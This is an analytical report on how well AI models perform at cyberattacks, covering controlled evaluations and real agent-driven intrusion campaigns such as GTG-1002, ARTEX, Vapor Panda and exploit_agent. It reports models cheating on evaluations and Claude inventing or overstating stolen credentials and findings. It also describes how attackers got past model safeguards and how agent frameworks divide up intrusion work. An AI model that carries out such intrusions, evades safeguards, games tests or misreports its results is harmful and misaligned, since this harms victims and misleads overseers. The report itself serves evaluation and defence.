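The PaperCut campaign shows what one operator achieved, but not how much the result depended on the model. Controlled tests are better for measuring the model's contribution, because an evaluator can give several models the same target, tools and budget and count how often each succeeds.

Controlled tests measure three abilities that news coverage often treats as one: finding a flaw, turning a flaw into a working exploit, and completing a multi-step intrusion across several machines. An attacker may not need all three. The PaperCut operator, for example, could work from published fixes and did not need to find a flaw.

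Until recently, models could do very little in controlled tests of hacking skill. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests them with capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a small practice system and retrieve a hidden string. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026), the best models of two years earlier could barely complete beginner-level cyber tasks, and no model completed an expert-level exercise before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at expert-level exercises.

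### Finding flaws

The most detailed account of flaw-finding comes from Anthropic, which developed the model tested. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes about a month of tests, mainly on widely used open-source software. The researchers put each program and its source code in an isolated environment with no internet connection, then started Claude Code, Anthropic's agent framework for programming, and essentially asked it to find a vulnerability. The agent read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, ran the program to check, and wrote a report. Many agents worked in parallel, each on a different file, starting with those the model had rated most likely to contain flaws. Another copy of the model then reviewed the reports and filtered out trivial ones. In almost every case, no human helped after the first prompt.

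Some of the flaws were very old. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, lets an outsider crash machines over the network. Another had been in FFmpeg, video software that is among the most heavily tested programs in the world, for 16 years. A 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD gives an outsider complete control of a server that runs a certain file-sharing service. Age is a poor guide to how serious a flaw is, though. The FreeBSD flaw is very serious, while Carlini and colleagues doubt that anyone could easily build a working exploit from the FFmpeg one.

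The OpenBSD search took a thousand runs, cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it.

Most of the flaws that Carlini and colleagues describe are memory errors, in which a program reads or writes outside the space set aside for it. They chose these partly because standard tools can confirm them automatically, which makes false reports rare. Mythos Preview also found logic flaws, such as ways around a login page, in which the program runs normally but allows something its designers meant to forbid. No tool confirms logic flaws as reliably, so the evidence for them is weaker.

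Anthropic claimed to have found thousands more flaws of high or critical severity. Outside contractors reviewed 198 of the reports, and their severity ratings matched the model's in 89% of them and were within one level in 98%. Carlini and colleagues extrapolate from this to more than a thousand further critical flaws. But they sent the contractors the reports that looked most severe, so the agreement may not hold for the rest. Vendors had fully patched fewer than 1% of the flaws when the assessment appeared, so Anthropic could not publish the details for outsiders to check. It instead published cryptographic fingerprints of some documents, which can later prove that Anthropic held the documents in April but not that their contents were correct.

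*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found the public evidence unclear on whether Mythos Preview detected flaws that earlier models would have missed. Reports of high- and critical-severity flaws from 21 notable organisations exceeded their 2025 baseline by 142% in April 2026 and by 262% in May. However, Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in usage credits to search their own software, and more searching would have turned up more flaws even with an older model. Epoch AI also cites the startup AISLE, which claims that some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased, although recognising a known flaw is easier than finding it in a large body of code.

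The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited library for transferring data, had reportedly used several AI scanners before they tried Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the earlier tools. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that AI systems were already very good at finding flaws. Alternatively, curl may have had too few flaws left for any model to stand out.

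A better comparison would give the old and new models the same code and the same number of tries. One of Anthropic's internal tests comes close. Each model gets one run at each of roughly 7,000 entry points into about a thousand open-source projects, and the researchers grade the worst crash it causes from 1 (a basic crash) to 5 (full control of the program's execution). Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous leading model, caused about 250 to 275 crashes at levels 1 and 2, one at level 3, and none higher. Mythos Preview caused 595 at levels 1 and 2, a little over twice as many, plus a handful at levels 3 and 4, and it took full control of ten programs. These results fit Epoch AI's view that the clear advance was in exploiting flaws.

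### Turning a flaw into an exploit

Anthropic's best-known comparison tested whether Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview could exploit flaws in Firefox 147's JavaScript engine, the part of the browser that runs code from web pages. Opus 4.6 had found these flaws, and Mozilla had fixed them in the next version. Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 and gained partial control in 29 further attempts.

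According to a footnote, the target was a test program that imitated part of Firefox but lacked the browser's extra defences, including the sandbox that confines a web page's code, so none of the 181 exploits would have taken over a user's computer on its own. The comparison between the models is still valid because both attacked the same target.

Carlini and colleagues also gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known memory flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of that operating system, filed in 2024 and 2025. The model selected 40 that looked exploitable and tried to write an exploit for each that would give an ordinary user full control of the machine. More than half of these attempts succeeded, so the model exploited at least 21 of the original 100 flaws. One of the more complicated exploits took less than a day and cost less than $2,000. Some of this success could be recall, since in a few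 cases the model referred to published accounts of how to exploit the flaw. Carlini and colleagues doubt that recall explains much, because the model wrote exploits of similar difficulty for flaws that nobody had published.

Mythos Preview also failed at some tasks. It found flaws in the Linux kernel that an attacker could trigger remotely, but after several thousand scans it had not exploited any of them, because the kernel has several layers of defence. It also found a flaw in the software that separates customers' virtual machines in the cloud, but could not turn it into a working exploit.

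*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, May 2026) reports results on three larger tests. Academic groups led the work on ExploitBench and ExploitGym, and Anthropic developed SCONE-bench with outside partners. V8 is the JavaScript engine in Chrome and many other programs. A smart contract is a program that holds and moves cryptocurrency.

| | ExploitBench | ExploitGym | SCONE-bench (updated) |
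|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | 41 fixed flaws in V8 | 898 fixed flaws in V8, Linux and other open-source programs | 12 smart contracts that thieves exploited after 1 January 2026 |
| Help given | Vulnerable version and the fix | Source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it | The contract; the model must find the flaw |
| Conditions | V8's sandbox on | Main defences off | Local simulation |
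| Attempts | Three in each of two variants, 300 turns each | One, with a two-hour limit | Eight |
| Mythos Preview | Ran its own code on 21 | Succeeded on 157 | Exploited all 12, for a simulated $35 million |
| Comparison | No other model succeeded with the standard framework | Opus 4.6 succeeded on 15 | The next-best model took about $20 million |

ExploitBench gives models the fix, which helps them a great deal because it points to the flaw. Attackers who exploit n-days also have the fix, so the benchmark is fairly realistic for n-days but provides little evidence about zero-days. A successful exploit in the test gives control of roughly one browser tab, and an attacker would need further exploits to reach the rest of the computer.

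ExploitGym is not limited to flaws that can lead to code execution. It estimated for Epoch AI that 60–70% of them can, so Mythos Preview's 157 successes are about 17% of all flaws but about 27% of the feasible ones. SCONE-bench's dollar totals depend heavily on which contracts held the most money, so I would put less weight on them than on the number of contracts exploited.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber tests, most of them about exploits, into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the trend. Some commentators had called the two models equal, partly because they used results from an earlier checkpoint (a version saved during training) of Mythos Preview.

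By September, GPT-6 Astra had exceeded these scores. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports 100% on ExploitBench, but OpenAI was concerned that material about the test's older flaws might have been in the training data. It built a second test from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on OpenAI's figures, says that the score falls to 39% on a version rebuilt without historical flaws, which appears to be this second test. Memorisation may not explain the whole drop, since the newer flaws may be harder to exploit. During the test, Astra also found and used two zero-days, which it could not have memorised.

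OpenAI reports that, in tests led by human experts, Astra broke out of a hardened browser's sandbox and ran commands on the host computer. OpenAI does not say how many attempts there were or how much the experts contributed.

The security company Irregular worked with OpenAI on its evaluation. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives totals for FrontierCyber, a set of 226 challenges on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware. The model receives an objective, but nobody has planted a flaw or worked out a path for it. Astra solved 86 challenges, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither solved any in the "Elite" category. The other difficulty labels are only a rough guide, because GPT-5.6 Sol solved a larger share of the Hard challenges (17%) than of the Easy ones (14%).

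### Completing an intrusion

A model can write good exploits and still fail to carry out an attack. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* notes that models often do well on single tasks, such as analysing a network, but fail when they have to put the tasks in order or recover from their own errors. Evaluators test for these failures on a cyber range, a simulated network whose flaws form a path from the starting point to a goal.

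AISI's range "The Last Ones" simulates a company network with about 20 machines in four sections. The agent starts with access to the network and must steal data from a protected internal database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) lists 32 steps, covering reconnaissance, exploitation, credential theft, lateral movement, reverse engineering and further work to establish access. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete them. The models work in a simple agent framework with standard penetration-testing tools and a budget of up to 100 million tokens (the words and word fragments a model processes).

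In April 2026, AISI reported that Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones, a 32-step cyber range, in 3 of 10 attempts, the first model to do so. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It could not complete Cooling Tower, a second range that involves industrial control systems, but it got stuck in the office-network part, so the attempts did not really test its skill on the industrial part. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May, reports that a later checkpoint completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10.

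Ten attempts per checkpoint are too few for a precise comparison. With 3 successes in 10, the true success rate could plausibly be from about 7% to 65%, and with 6 in 10, from about 26% to 88%. If the two checkpoints were equally good and completed nine of the 20 runs between them, chance alone would produce a gap of three or more successes about 37% of the time. Cooling Tower provides separate evidence that the later checkpoint was better.

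Even the lower rate could be useful to an attacker, because someone who makes five independent attempts at 30% each has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of a full 100-million-token run at roughly $85 for Opus 4.6, so repeated attempts may cost far less than a company's data is worth. But in a real network, each failed attempt could alert the defenders, and later attempts would then no longer be independent.

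Newer models have done better on CyScenarioBench, Irregular's set of ten multi-stage attack scenarios. Epoch AI lists average success rates of 16.6% for Claude Opus 4.8, 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 36.7% for its successor, Mythos 5. Irregular reports 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 59% for Astra, which succeeded at least once in nine of the ten scenarios. Capability results from AISI's two ranges would be a useful independent check, but AISI's blog had listed none for Astra or Claude Opus 5.5 by 26 October 2026.

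Open-weight models, which anyone can download, lag behind the best closed models. Across its cyber tests, AISI put two of them, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, four to seven months behind. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps of The Last Ones, then stalled and finished about level with the older Opus 4.5. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5. The PaperCut agents also ran on a DeepSeek model, so an attacker with enough poorly protected targets does not need the most capable model.

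### How quickly the tasks are getting longer

AISI also tracks progress with a cyber time horizon, the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would take. Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months, which implies that it grows by a factor of nearly three each year. In February 2026, it revised the estimate to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, or a factor of nearly six each year.

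Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. At one doubling every 4.7 months, it should take a little over two years to go from 16 minutes to 12 hours, the length of the longest task in the suite. Within about eight months of Sonnet 4.5's release, Mythos Preview completed all six tasks longer than eight hours on every attempt. Part of that gap already existed, because Sonnet 4.5 was not the best cyber model of its time. AISI does not know whether the jump is a one-off or the start of a faster trend.

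The exact numbers are uncertain. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. Only six tasks take a human eight hours or more, and few people have been timed on those. The tasks are also self-contained puzzles, each covering a narrow skill, so a 12-hour horizon does not mean a model can do 12 hours of a real intruder's work. However, the 4.7-month estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out. A separate series from METR, a non-profit that measures AI systems' ability to complete long tasks, implies a doubling time of 4.2 months for software engineering.

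AISI no longer has tasks that are hard enough for the latest models. It limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare new models with old ones. Without that limit, the latest models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a horizon.

### What carries over to real networks

Some test conditions make models look more dangerous than they would be in practice, and others do the opposite.

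The most important omission is a live defender. AISI's ranges have no security staff or defensive software, and agents face no penalty for setting off alarms, so the results overstate what a model could do against a company that watches its network. Irregular's results suggest that the difference could be large. Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in almost every category, but on tasks that test evasion the two scored 52% and 51%. Irregular also saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's expert-led tests did produce successful attacks on a hardened browser and operating system, but the two organisations may define "hardened" differently. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* argues that evaluators should add active defenders, and AISI plans to do so.

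The designers of a range also build in a route to the goal. A real network may not have one, or an intruder may not find it in time. The PaperCut agents, for example, rarely gained full control of a victim's network. The comparison is rough, since the model and the networks were different, but it is a reason not to treat 6 out of 10 as the chance that an attacker would take over a given company's network. The Last Ones is also small. It takes an expert 20 hours, while Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* says a full offensive operation can take weeks or months.

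Tests that give a model a starting foothold overstate its ability to carry out a whole attack, but by less than one might think, because intruders often get in with stolen passwords. Supplying source code is realistic for Linux or OpenBSD, whose code anyone can read. It would be unrealistic for closed software, although Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview can also reconstruct plausible source code from a finished program and then find flaws in it. Switching off a target's defences, as in the Firefox and ExploitGym tests, makes exploitation easier than on an ordinary machine.

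Evaluators often switch off the model's safeguards as well. AISI has disabled developers' cyber classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests) to measure underlying ability, and OpenAI's exploit results for Astra come from a special access programme rather than the ordinary product. These scores overstate what a member of the public could get from the model, but not what someone could do after getting around the safeguards. For an open-weight model, the unrestricted score is the relevant one because users can remove the safeguards.

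A model can also get a high score in ways the test's designers did not intend. In ExploitGym, Mythos Preview retrieved the hidden string 226 times, but used the assigned flaw in only 157 of them. Counting the other 69 would overstate its skill with the assigned flaw, although a real attacker could use any flaw that worked. Shortcuts that exploit the test itself are a bigger problem because they may have no counterpart in a real network. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports AISI's finding that five models broke the rules in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs.

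Limits on time and money, by contrast, can make tests understate what models can do. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports that no tested model completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens, so an evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have scored every model at zero. Older models gained little from a larger budget because, according to AISI, they lost track of their progress and could not recover from failures. Newer models keep improving with more tokens, and Mythos Preview was still gaining at 100 million. A fixed budget therefore understates the abilities of recent models most and can make progress between generations look slower than it is.

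The agent framework matters for the same reason. AISI uses a simple one, and a determined attacker could build one better suited to the job. On ExploitBench, one other model could not exploit any of the flaws to run its own code when using the standard framework, but it succeeded on two with a proprietary framework. Scoring each run separately also leaves out what one attempt can contribute to the next. RAND observed an agent building on progress that a different model had already made on a target, which saved time and money.

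AI developers produced many of the striking results by testing their own models, which could bias the results either way. A company has the best access to its own model and can remove safeguards that would hamper an outsider, so its tests may come closer to the model's full ability. But it also chooses which successes to describe and has an interest in making the model look powerful. Outside checks reduce the risk of bias for some results. Anthropic ran the Claude models on ExploitBench, but a program scored the results and the benchmark's creators verified them from the transcripts. AISI ran the tests on its cyber ranges itself. Anthropic's claims about thousands of undisclosed flaws had much weaker support when it made them, because outsiders had to rely largely on its account.

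AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once somebody had given it access. Many organisations have networks like this. None of these tests measured whether current models could do the same to a bank with staff monitoring security alerts overnight.

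## What have attackers done with autonomous systems?

Real intrusions show how agents perform outside tests, but the evidence is less exact than test results because almost nobody sees a whole attack. The company that runs the model sees the attacker's requests, while a security company sees traces on the victims' machines. The best evidence comes from servers that attackers leave open to the internet, which may hold both the operator's instructions and the agents' commands. How much we know about the division of work between people and the system depends largely on which of these sources is available.

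The cases run roughly from the most human involvement to the least.

### People break in and an agent takes over

In November 2026, the security company Kaspersky described a campaign against educational institutions in several African and Latin American countries. According to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026), the attackers broke in by hand through a database server, looked around for about a day, and did nothing for two weeks. They then installed an agent using CyberStrikeAI, an open-source framework for penetration testing. The language model ran on the attackers' side. The program on the victim's machine contained no AI and only carried out the commands it received.

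The agent secured its access and surveyed the machine within two minutes, then spent about five hours mapping the network. A few days later, it moved to other machines, collected passwords and exported a database, all in less than an hour. The attackers controlled domain administrator accounts three to four days after they installed the agent, but the reported activity took only about six hours. The gaps may reflect the operators' schedule, since they restarted their server mostly during business hours. Kaspersky found signs that they spoke Chinese but did not connect them to a known group.

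### GTG-1002

In the campaign that Anthropic calls GTG-1002, the agent also carried out the break-ins. Anthropic noticed the campaign in September 2025, disclosed it in November and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Security Today's *AI Used as Part of Sophisticated Espionage Campaign* (2025) reports that the attackers used Claude Code against roughly 30 targets worldwide and succeeded in a small number of cases. The targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

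People chose and ranked the targets, according to SecurityBrief Asia. They got around Claude's safeguards, then handed over to an attack framework that did most of the intrusion work. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign.

Anthropic also reported that Claude overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. It claimed to have passwords that did not work, and it presented public information as secret. The attackers therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic regarded as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Some of these errors are easier to fix than others, because an agent can test a password by trying it but has no equally simple way to check whether a document is secret.

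Outside researchers could check little of Anthropic's account, because the company did not name the victims or publish technical traces, such as network addresses, that other companies could have looked for in their own logs. Anthropic has an interest in making its model look powerful, although the case was also embarrassing because its own product carried out the attack. The basic claim seems credible, because Anthropic could read the requests. The 80–90% figure is harder to interpret, because an agent can issue most of the commands without making most of the important decisions.

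### How ARTEX turns a goal into commands

In July 2026, a developer who uses the name Autumn-27 published ARTEX, an open-source framework for autonomous penetration testing, on GitHub. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), an alert of 13 November, says that various attackers had used it since at least August against banks, governments, hospitals, energy companies and others.

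The operator sets the scope and states a goal in ordinary language. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese, North Korean Hackers Adopt ARTEX AI Offensive Framework* (2026) explains that one model breaks the goal into objectives the system can verify. A planner agent then chooses tasks, worker agents carry them out with ordinary hacking tools, and a reporter agent writes up the results for the operator.

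Black Engineer's *Agentic AI and Sustained Cyberattacks* describes how the agents coordinate through two shared records. One lists the target's domains, servers and services, and the other lists the goals, the steps attempted and the flaws found. When a worker updates the records, the planner uses the new information to choose the next task. This is the ordinary agent loop, with the work divided among several agents.

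ARTEX has no model of its own, although the FBI's alert calls its agents "super intelligence" agents. The FBI says it can use Claude, GPT, DeepSeek, GLM, Grok and Kimi. On the attackers' installations that researchers have analysed, DeepSeek's Flash models were the most common. They were cheap and capable enough, and they showed no noticeable guardrails when the operator presented the job as penetration testing.

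The FBI and Microsoft both report that some intrusions went from initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours. According to @IT's *「人間とは明らかに違う」、15分でシステム深部に入り込むARTEX ログで分かる攻撃の特徴と痕跡*, a Japanese account of Google's findings on an overlapping set of attacks, the attackers usually needed about four hours to get deep into a system, and 15 minutes in the fastest case. Google also starts timing later, when the attackers compromise the first account. Three hours therefore seems faster than usual, if Microsoft and Google mean roughly the same thing by "privileged" and "deep" access.

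### The South Korean banks

The clearest theft in any ARTEX case was from South Korean financial institutions. The FBI says the attacks were financially motivated and the attackers took personal information about approximately 67,000 people. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* reports that CrowdStrike considers the culprit more likely an individual in China than a confirmed state-linked group. Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack* reports that the suspect allegedly used ARTEX with Claude Code.

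AISI's ranges could not show whether an agent can get into a well-defended bank, and this case is only a partial answer. The FBI says ARTEX is particularly good at finding neglected systems on the edge of an organisation, such as partner portals, sales tools and the servers behind mobile apps. A bank may monitor its core systems closely and still lose customer data through an unmonitored portal.

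It is also unclear how the suspect and the agents divided the work. The FBI believes ARTEX lets people with minimal expertise run complex intrusions, and one person's attack on several financial institutions fits that view. But someone who works alone may still be an expert, so the case is weak evidence of what novices can do.

### The ConnectWise customers

ConnectWise sells software to IT firms that manage computers for smaller companies. Its Cloud Backup application copies customers' email and files from Microsoft 365. To allow this, each customer gives the application broad access to its tenant, the customer's own area of Microsoft's cloud. Anyone who holds the application's credential can then sign in to all those tenants without a user's password.

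Attackers obtained such a credential, and ConnectWise has not explained how. Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) attributes the attack to Storm-0940, a group that Microsoft considers aligned with the Chinese state. *Chinese-linked hackers use AI to compromise firms globally* (Singh, 2026) reports that ConnectWise's chief executive accepted that assessment, partly because of Microsoft's analysis, and that the Chinese embassy in Washington rejected it.

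Several very different victim counts have circulated. Most of them are compatible, because they count different things. Huntress monitors small and medium-sized businesses.

| Number of tenants | Who counted | What the number covers |
|---|---|---|
| More than 2,250 | Microsoft | Storm-0940 attempted to sign in |
| Almost 1,000 | Huntress, by 19 October | Sign-in activity came from the attackers' address |
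| More than 300 | Huntress, by 19 October | Those sign-ins succeeded |
| 162 | Huntress, by 16 October | Huntress had confirmed unauthorised sign-ins |

The FBI stated that the compromise "enabled access to more than 2,250 downstream tenants". But The Vanguard USA's *Microsoft ties Storm-0940 and ARTEX AI to ConnectWise attack* (2026) quotes Microsoft as saying that the group used ARTEX "to attempt to sign-in". Microsoft's wording is more reliable because Microsoft runs the sign-in system. If attempts succeeded as often across all 2,250 tenants as in Huntress's data, the attackers got into roughly 700. That estimate may be too high, since Huntress's customers are the sort of businesses likely to use ConnectWise.

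Tom's Hardware reports that the peak rate of 2,900 sign-in attempts per minute came from an attack in which the group guessed passwords for 327 accounts at eight organisations. None of the more than 151,000 attempts in that attack succeeded. Microsoft's summary mistakenly connects the rate with the 2,250 tenants, which were part of a separate attack. The sign-ins with stolen application credentials were much slower, with one burst of a little over 200 in just under four minutes.

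It is unclear how much the agents added to the ConnectWise attack. Microsoft says that ARTEX sped up scanning, password guessing and the abuse of the applications. But the attack reached so many companies because they had already given the backup application access. Huntress saw sign-ins a few seconds apart in a fixed order, which suggested an ordinary script working through a list (Help Net Security's *ConnectWise suspends Cloud Backup service after attackers abuse its Microsoft 365 access* (2026)). The attackers also tried 16 tenants in areas like national security and trade, but failed because most of these organisations did not use ConnectWise, according to iTnews' *Stolen ConnectWise 'SkyKick' credential exposed Microsoft 365 tenants* (2026). Better planning might have ruled out these targets.

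The damage inside the tenants is only partly known. In one, a ConnectWise application gave itself the highest administrator role, and new credentials then appeared in two other trusted applications. These credentials were valid until 2028, so the intruders could have returned after ConnectWise cancelled the stolen one. ITPro's *ConnectWise breach* quotes Huntress describing this behaviour as "fast, scripted, and notably indiscriminate". Huntress also saw ConnectWise applications give themselves administrator roles in about 50 organisations, but ConnectWise's own automation may explain those cases.

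Microsoft warns that a successful sign-in does not prove anyone took data. ConnectWise says the stored backups are intact, but it cannot see into its customers' tenants and so cannot tell what happened there. Customers also could not restore their data while the service was offline.

### Vapor Panda

The human role is clearer in a campaign by Vapor Panda, an espionage group that CrowdStrike links to China, because CrowdStrike recovered transcripts of the operator's instructions. Over 11 days from 17 October 2026, a single ARTEX controller attacked more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries. Targets included foreign ministries, American defence and semiconductor companies, and telecommunications providers. ARTEX ran mostly on DeepSeek but also used a second commercial model, which CrowdStrike could not identify.

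The operator gave the agents orders in Chinese, labelled "human instruction". The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026) reports that these included extracting administrators' passwords and finding Windows machines without CrowdStrike's security software. The operator also supplied stolen material. The agents read mailboxes at a Greek government body using authentication keys that came from a 2022 copy of the mail server's directory and evidently still worked. An attacker with the same framework but not those keys would have needed another way in.

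The agents chose their own steps between instructions. They pursued several routes at once and switched when one failed, according to a CrowdStrike report quoted in National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed*. At a pharmaceutical company, an agent combined two flaws and escalated its access to an enterprise administrator account.

Adam Meyers, who leads CrowdStrike's work on attackers, said that a person at a keyboard typically enters up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500. Many of an agent's commands are retries, so this doesn't mean ARTEX gets almost 40 times as far. The comparison also helps explain the problem with Anthropic's 80–90% figure. If a person entered 40 commands while agents issued 1,500, the agents would have done 97% of the work by that count, even if the person made every important decision.

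The planning agents read roughly 1.4 billion tokens in a single intrusion, 14 times the full budget in AISI's tests. At AISI's figure of $85 per 100 million tokens for Opus 4.6, this would cost about $1,200. The real cost was probably lower, since DeepSeek's models are cheap and the group may have run some models on its own hardware, as Korea JoongAng Daily's *China-linked hackers target Korean foreign policy organizations using AI tools* notes. That is very little for access to a foreign ministry, but much more than the $20 attempt in section 2's invented example. Agents may cost far more to use against hard targets than against easy ones.

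CrowdStrike's report confirmed that the attackers were active inside the networks of nine organisations, where they installed a backdoor. The company told the news site CyberScoop that the attackers had compromised about 140 of their targets. That figure includes organisations where CrowdStrike had only moderate confidence that an intrusion had succeeded.

Analysts disagree about the skill involved. According to iTnews, Google's Rohit Nambiar called the campaign a warning shot from unsophisticated "skids" (slang for people who rely on other people's hacking tools). Meyers describes Vapor Panda as already sophisticated and says AI let it attack hundreds of organisations at once. Meyers's view fits the evidence better. The techniques were familiar, but the operator already had old stolen keys and knew to look for machines without security software. Humans also seem to have done at least as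 much of the work as in GTG-1002. The bigger change is that Vapor Panda could use a framework anybody could download.

### How ARTEX spread after its developer withdrew it

Autumn-27, the developer of ARTEX, said the tool was for authorised testing and made its GitHub repository unavailable on 8 October 2026, after reports of abuse. The developer also condemned the misuse and denied taking part in it, according to Republic World's *China-Aligned Hackers Used AI Tool To Target Over 2,250 Cloud Environments Worldwide*.

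By then ARTEX had been public for about ten weeks, and other people had copied and modified it. Storm-0940 had been using it since September and swept the ConnectWise customers a week after the withdrawal. Vapor Panda's campaign began two days later. The Chinese security company ThreatBook said that ARTEX had started as a personal project by one of its product leads. In November the company claimed ownership and began selling access to a commercial version, ARTEX PRO. Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026) notes that Microsoft does not link ThreatBook to the attacks.

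On 25 November, Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) named six groups that had used ARTEX to speed up their existing work. Four are linked to China and two to North Korea. One of them, Salt Typhoon, had earlier broken into at least eight American telecommunications companies. The security company Infrawatch found more than 130 variants of ARTEX, and the FBI says researchers found over 1,600 ARTEX control consoles open to the internet in early November.

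None of these figures measures the number of attackers. Some consoles probably belong to legitimate testers, and one attacker may run several. CrowdStrike's count of attacks by agents rose from about 45 in September to 126 in October before the month ended, but better detection may explain part of the increase. Even so, these numbers give little support to the idea that the withdrawal reduced ARTEX's use.

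### CAIRN, PentAGI and home-made systems

Google and Mandiant also found the frameworks CAIRN, PentAGI and HexStrike AI in live intrusions they investigated from late August 2026, @IT reports. Once the attackers were inside, agents searched for routes through the network, checked what their access allowed and revised steps that failed. Google's findings show that attackers use CAIRN and PentAGI in real attacks, but we know much less about the results than about ARTEX's.

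An attacker can also work without a ready-made framework. In the second quarter of 2026, Mandiant investigated a suspected criminal who had compromised an organisation's cloud systems. According to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026), the attacker used a coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of agent instructions to plan, build and run a mass theft of credentials in under six hours. The agents managed the scanning, fixed problems and changed network addresses without manual help. They compromised thousands of third-party credentials. The attacker mainly contributed the initial access, the aim and the instructions.

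Between 3 October and 5 November, Amazon's decoy systems, which imitate AI services, received requests containing ARTEX agents' campaign records. Black Engineer says the records showed sustained operations with minimal human intervention, including one that used stolen AI access to search for more credentials. Such records can show what the agents did, but may not reveal a person directing the operation by other means.

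### exploit_agent

On 16 November 2026, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described exploit_agent, a framework that uses a published fix to create and launch an exploit without human involvement. Google found it on an exposed server where an attacker stored tools and stolen data. The framework connects several agents to a mix of frontier and locally run models, and it works from fixes for popular web applications.

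The PaperCut attacker also worked from a fix, but took part in developing and testing the exploit. A person still had to build exploit_agent and get access to the models. A person probably chose the victims too, since data about them suggested an interest in targeting French media, entertainment and education websites.

Google did not link the stolen data to exploit_agent's exploits, so the data may have come from other tools. Help Net Security reports that the server also held scripts for guessing passwords and for installing web shells, programs that give an intruder control of a web server. A comment in a configuration file called the project a "pilot", so it may have been at an early stage. The evidence shows that the operator had real victims and an automated process that ends by launching an exploit, but it does not confirm that this process had any victims.

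Google's statements about autonomy can seem contradictory. In September, it had "not yet observed" attackers using fully autonomous systems against real targets. Around the start of November, Nambiar said there was no evidence of hacking without a human in the loop. Two weeks later, Google described exploit_agent as the first case of attackers automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities without a human in the loop. Yet Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns* reports that, in the same November study, Google expected sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks to be still three to six months away.

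The November claims are consistent if we distinguish automating one stage of an attack from automating the whole attack. exploit_agent automated the step from fix to exploit. Google had not documented a fully autonomous attack, which would also include the work after the break-in, up to stealing data or achieving whatever else the attacker wanted.

### Stealth for velocity

Google found that current frameworks "trade stealth for velocity". The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reached the same conclusion on 24 November and observed that such tools interact with almost everything they find.

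@IT describes logs of this activity. ARTEX generated 27 events in 23 seconds while it checked what a cloud account was allowed to do. In another case, it wrote a test file to cloud storage and deleted it in less than half a second. Elsewhere, several agents working towards the same goal seem to have overwritten one another's work, and a single attempt to take control of a server left 240 log events. One intrusion used a company's own notification system to send test emails to more than 1,300 people inside the company, which risked exposing the break-in.

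Some of these attacks failed because agents lacked the necessary permissions or security software on the victims' machines blocked their attempts at lateral movement. But the FBI warns that ARTEX's speed leaves defenders little time to respond even when its traffic sets off an alert. Noisy agents can also go unnoticed for some time. Black Engineer describes a case involving the security company Barracuda in which an intrusion compromised about ten cloud accounts in 44 hours before anyone detected it.

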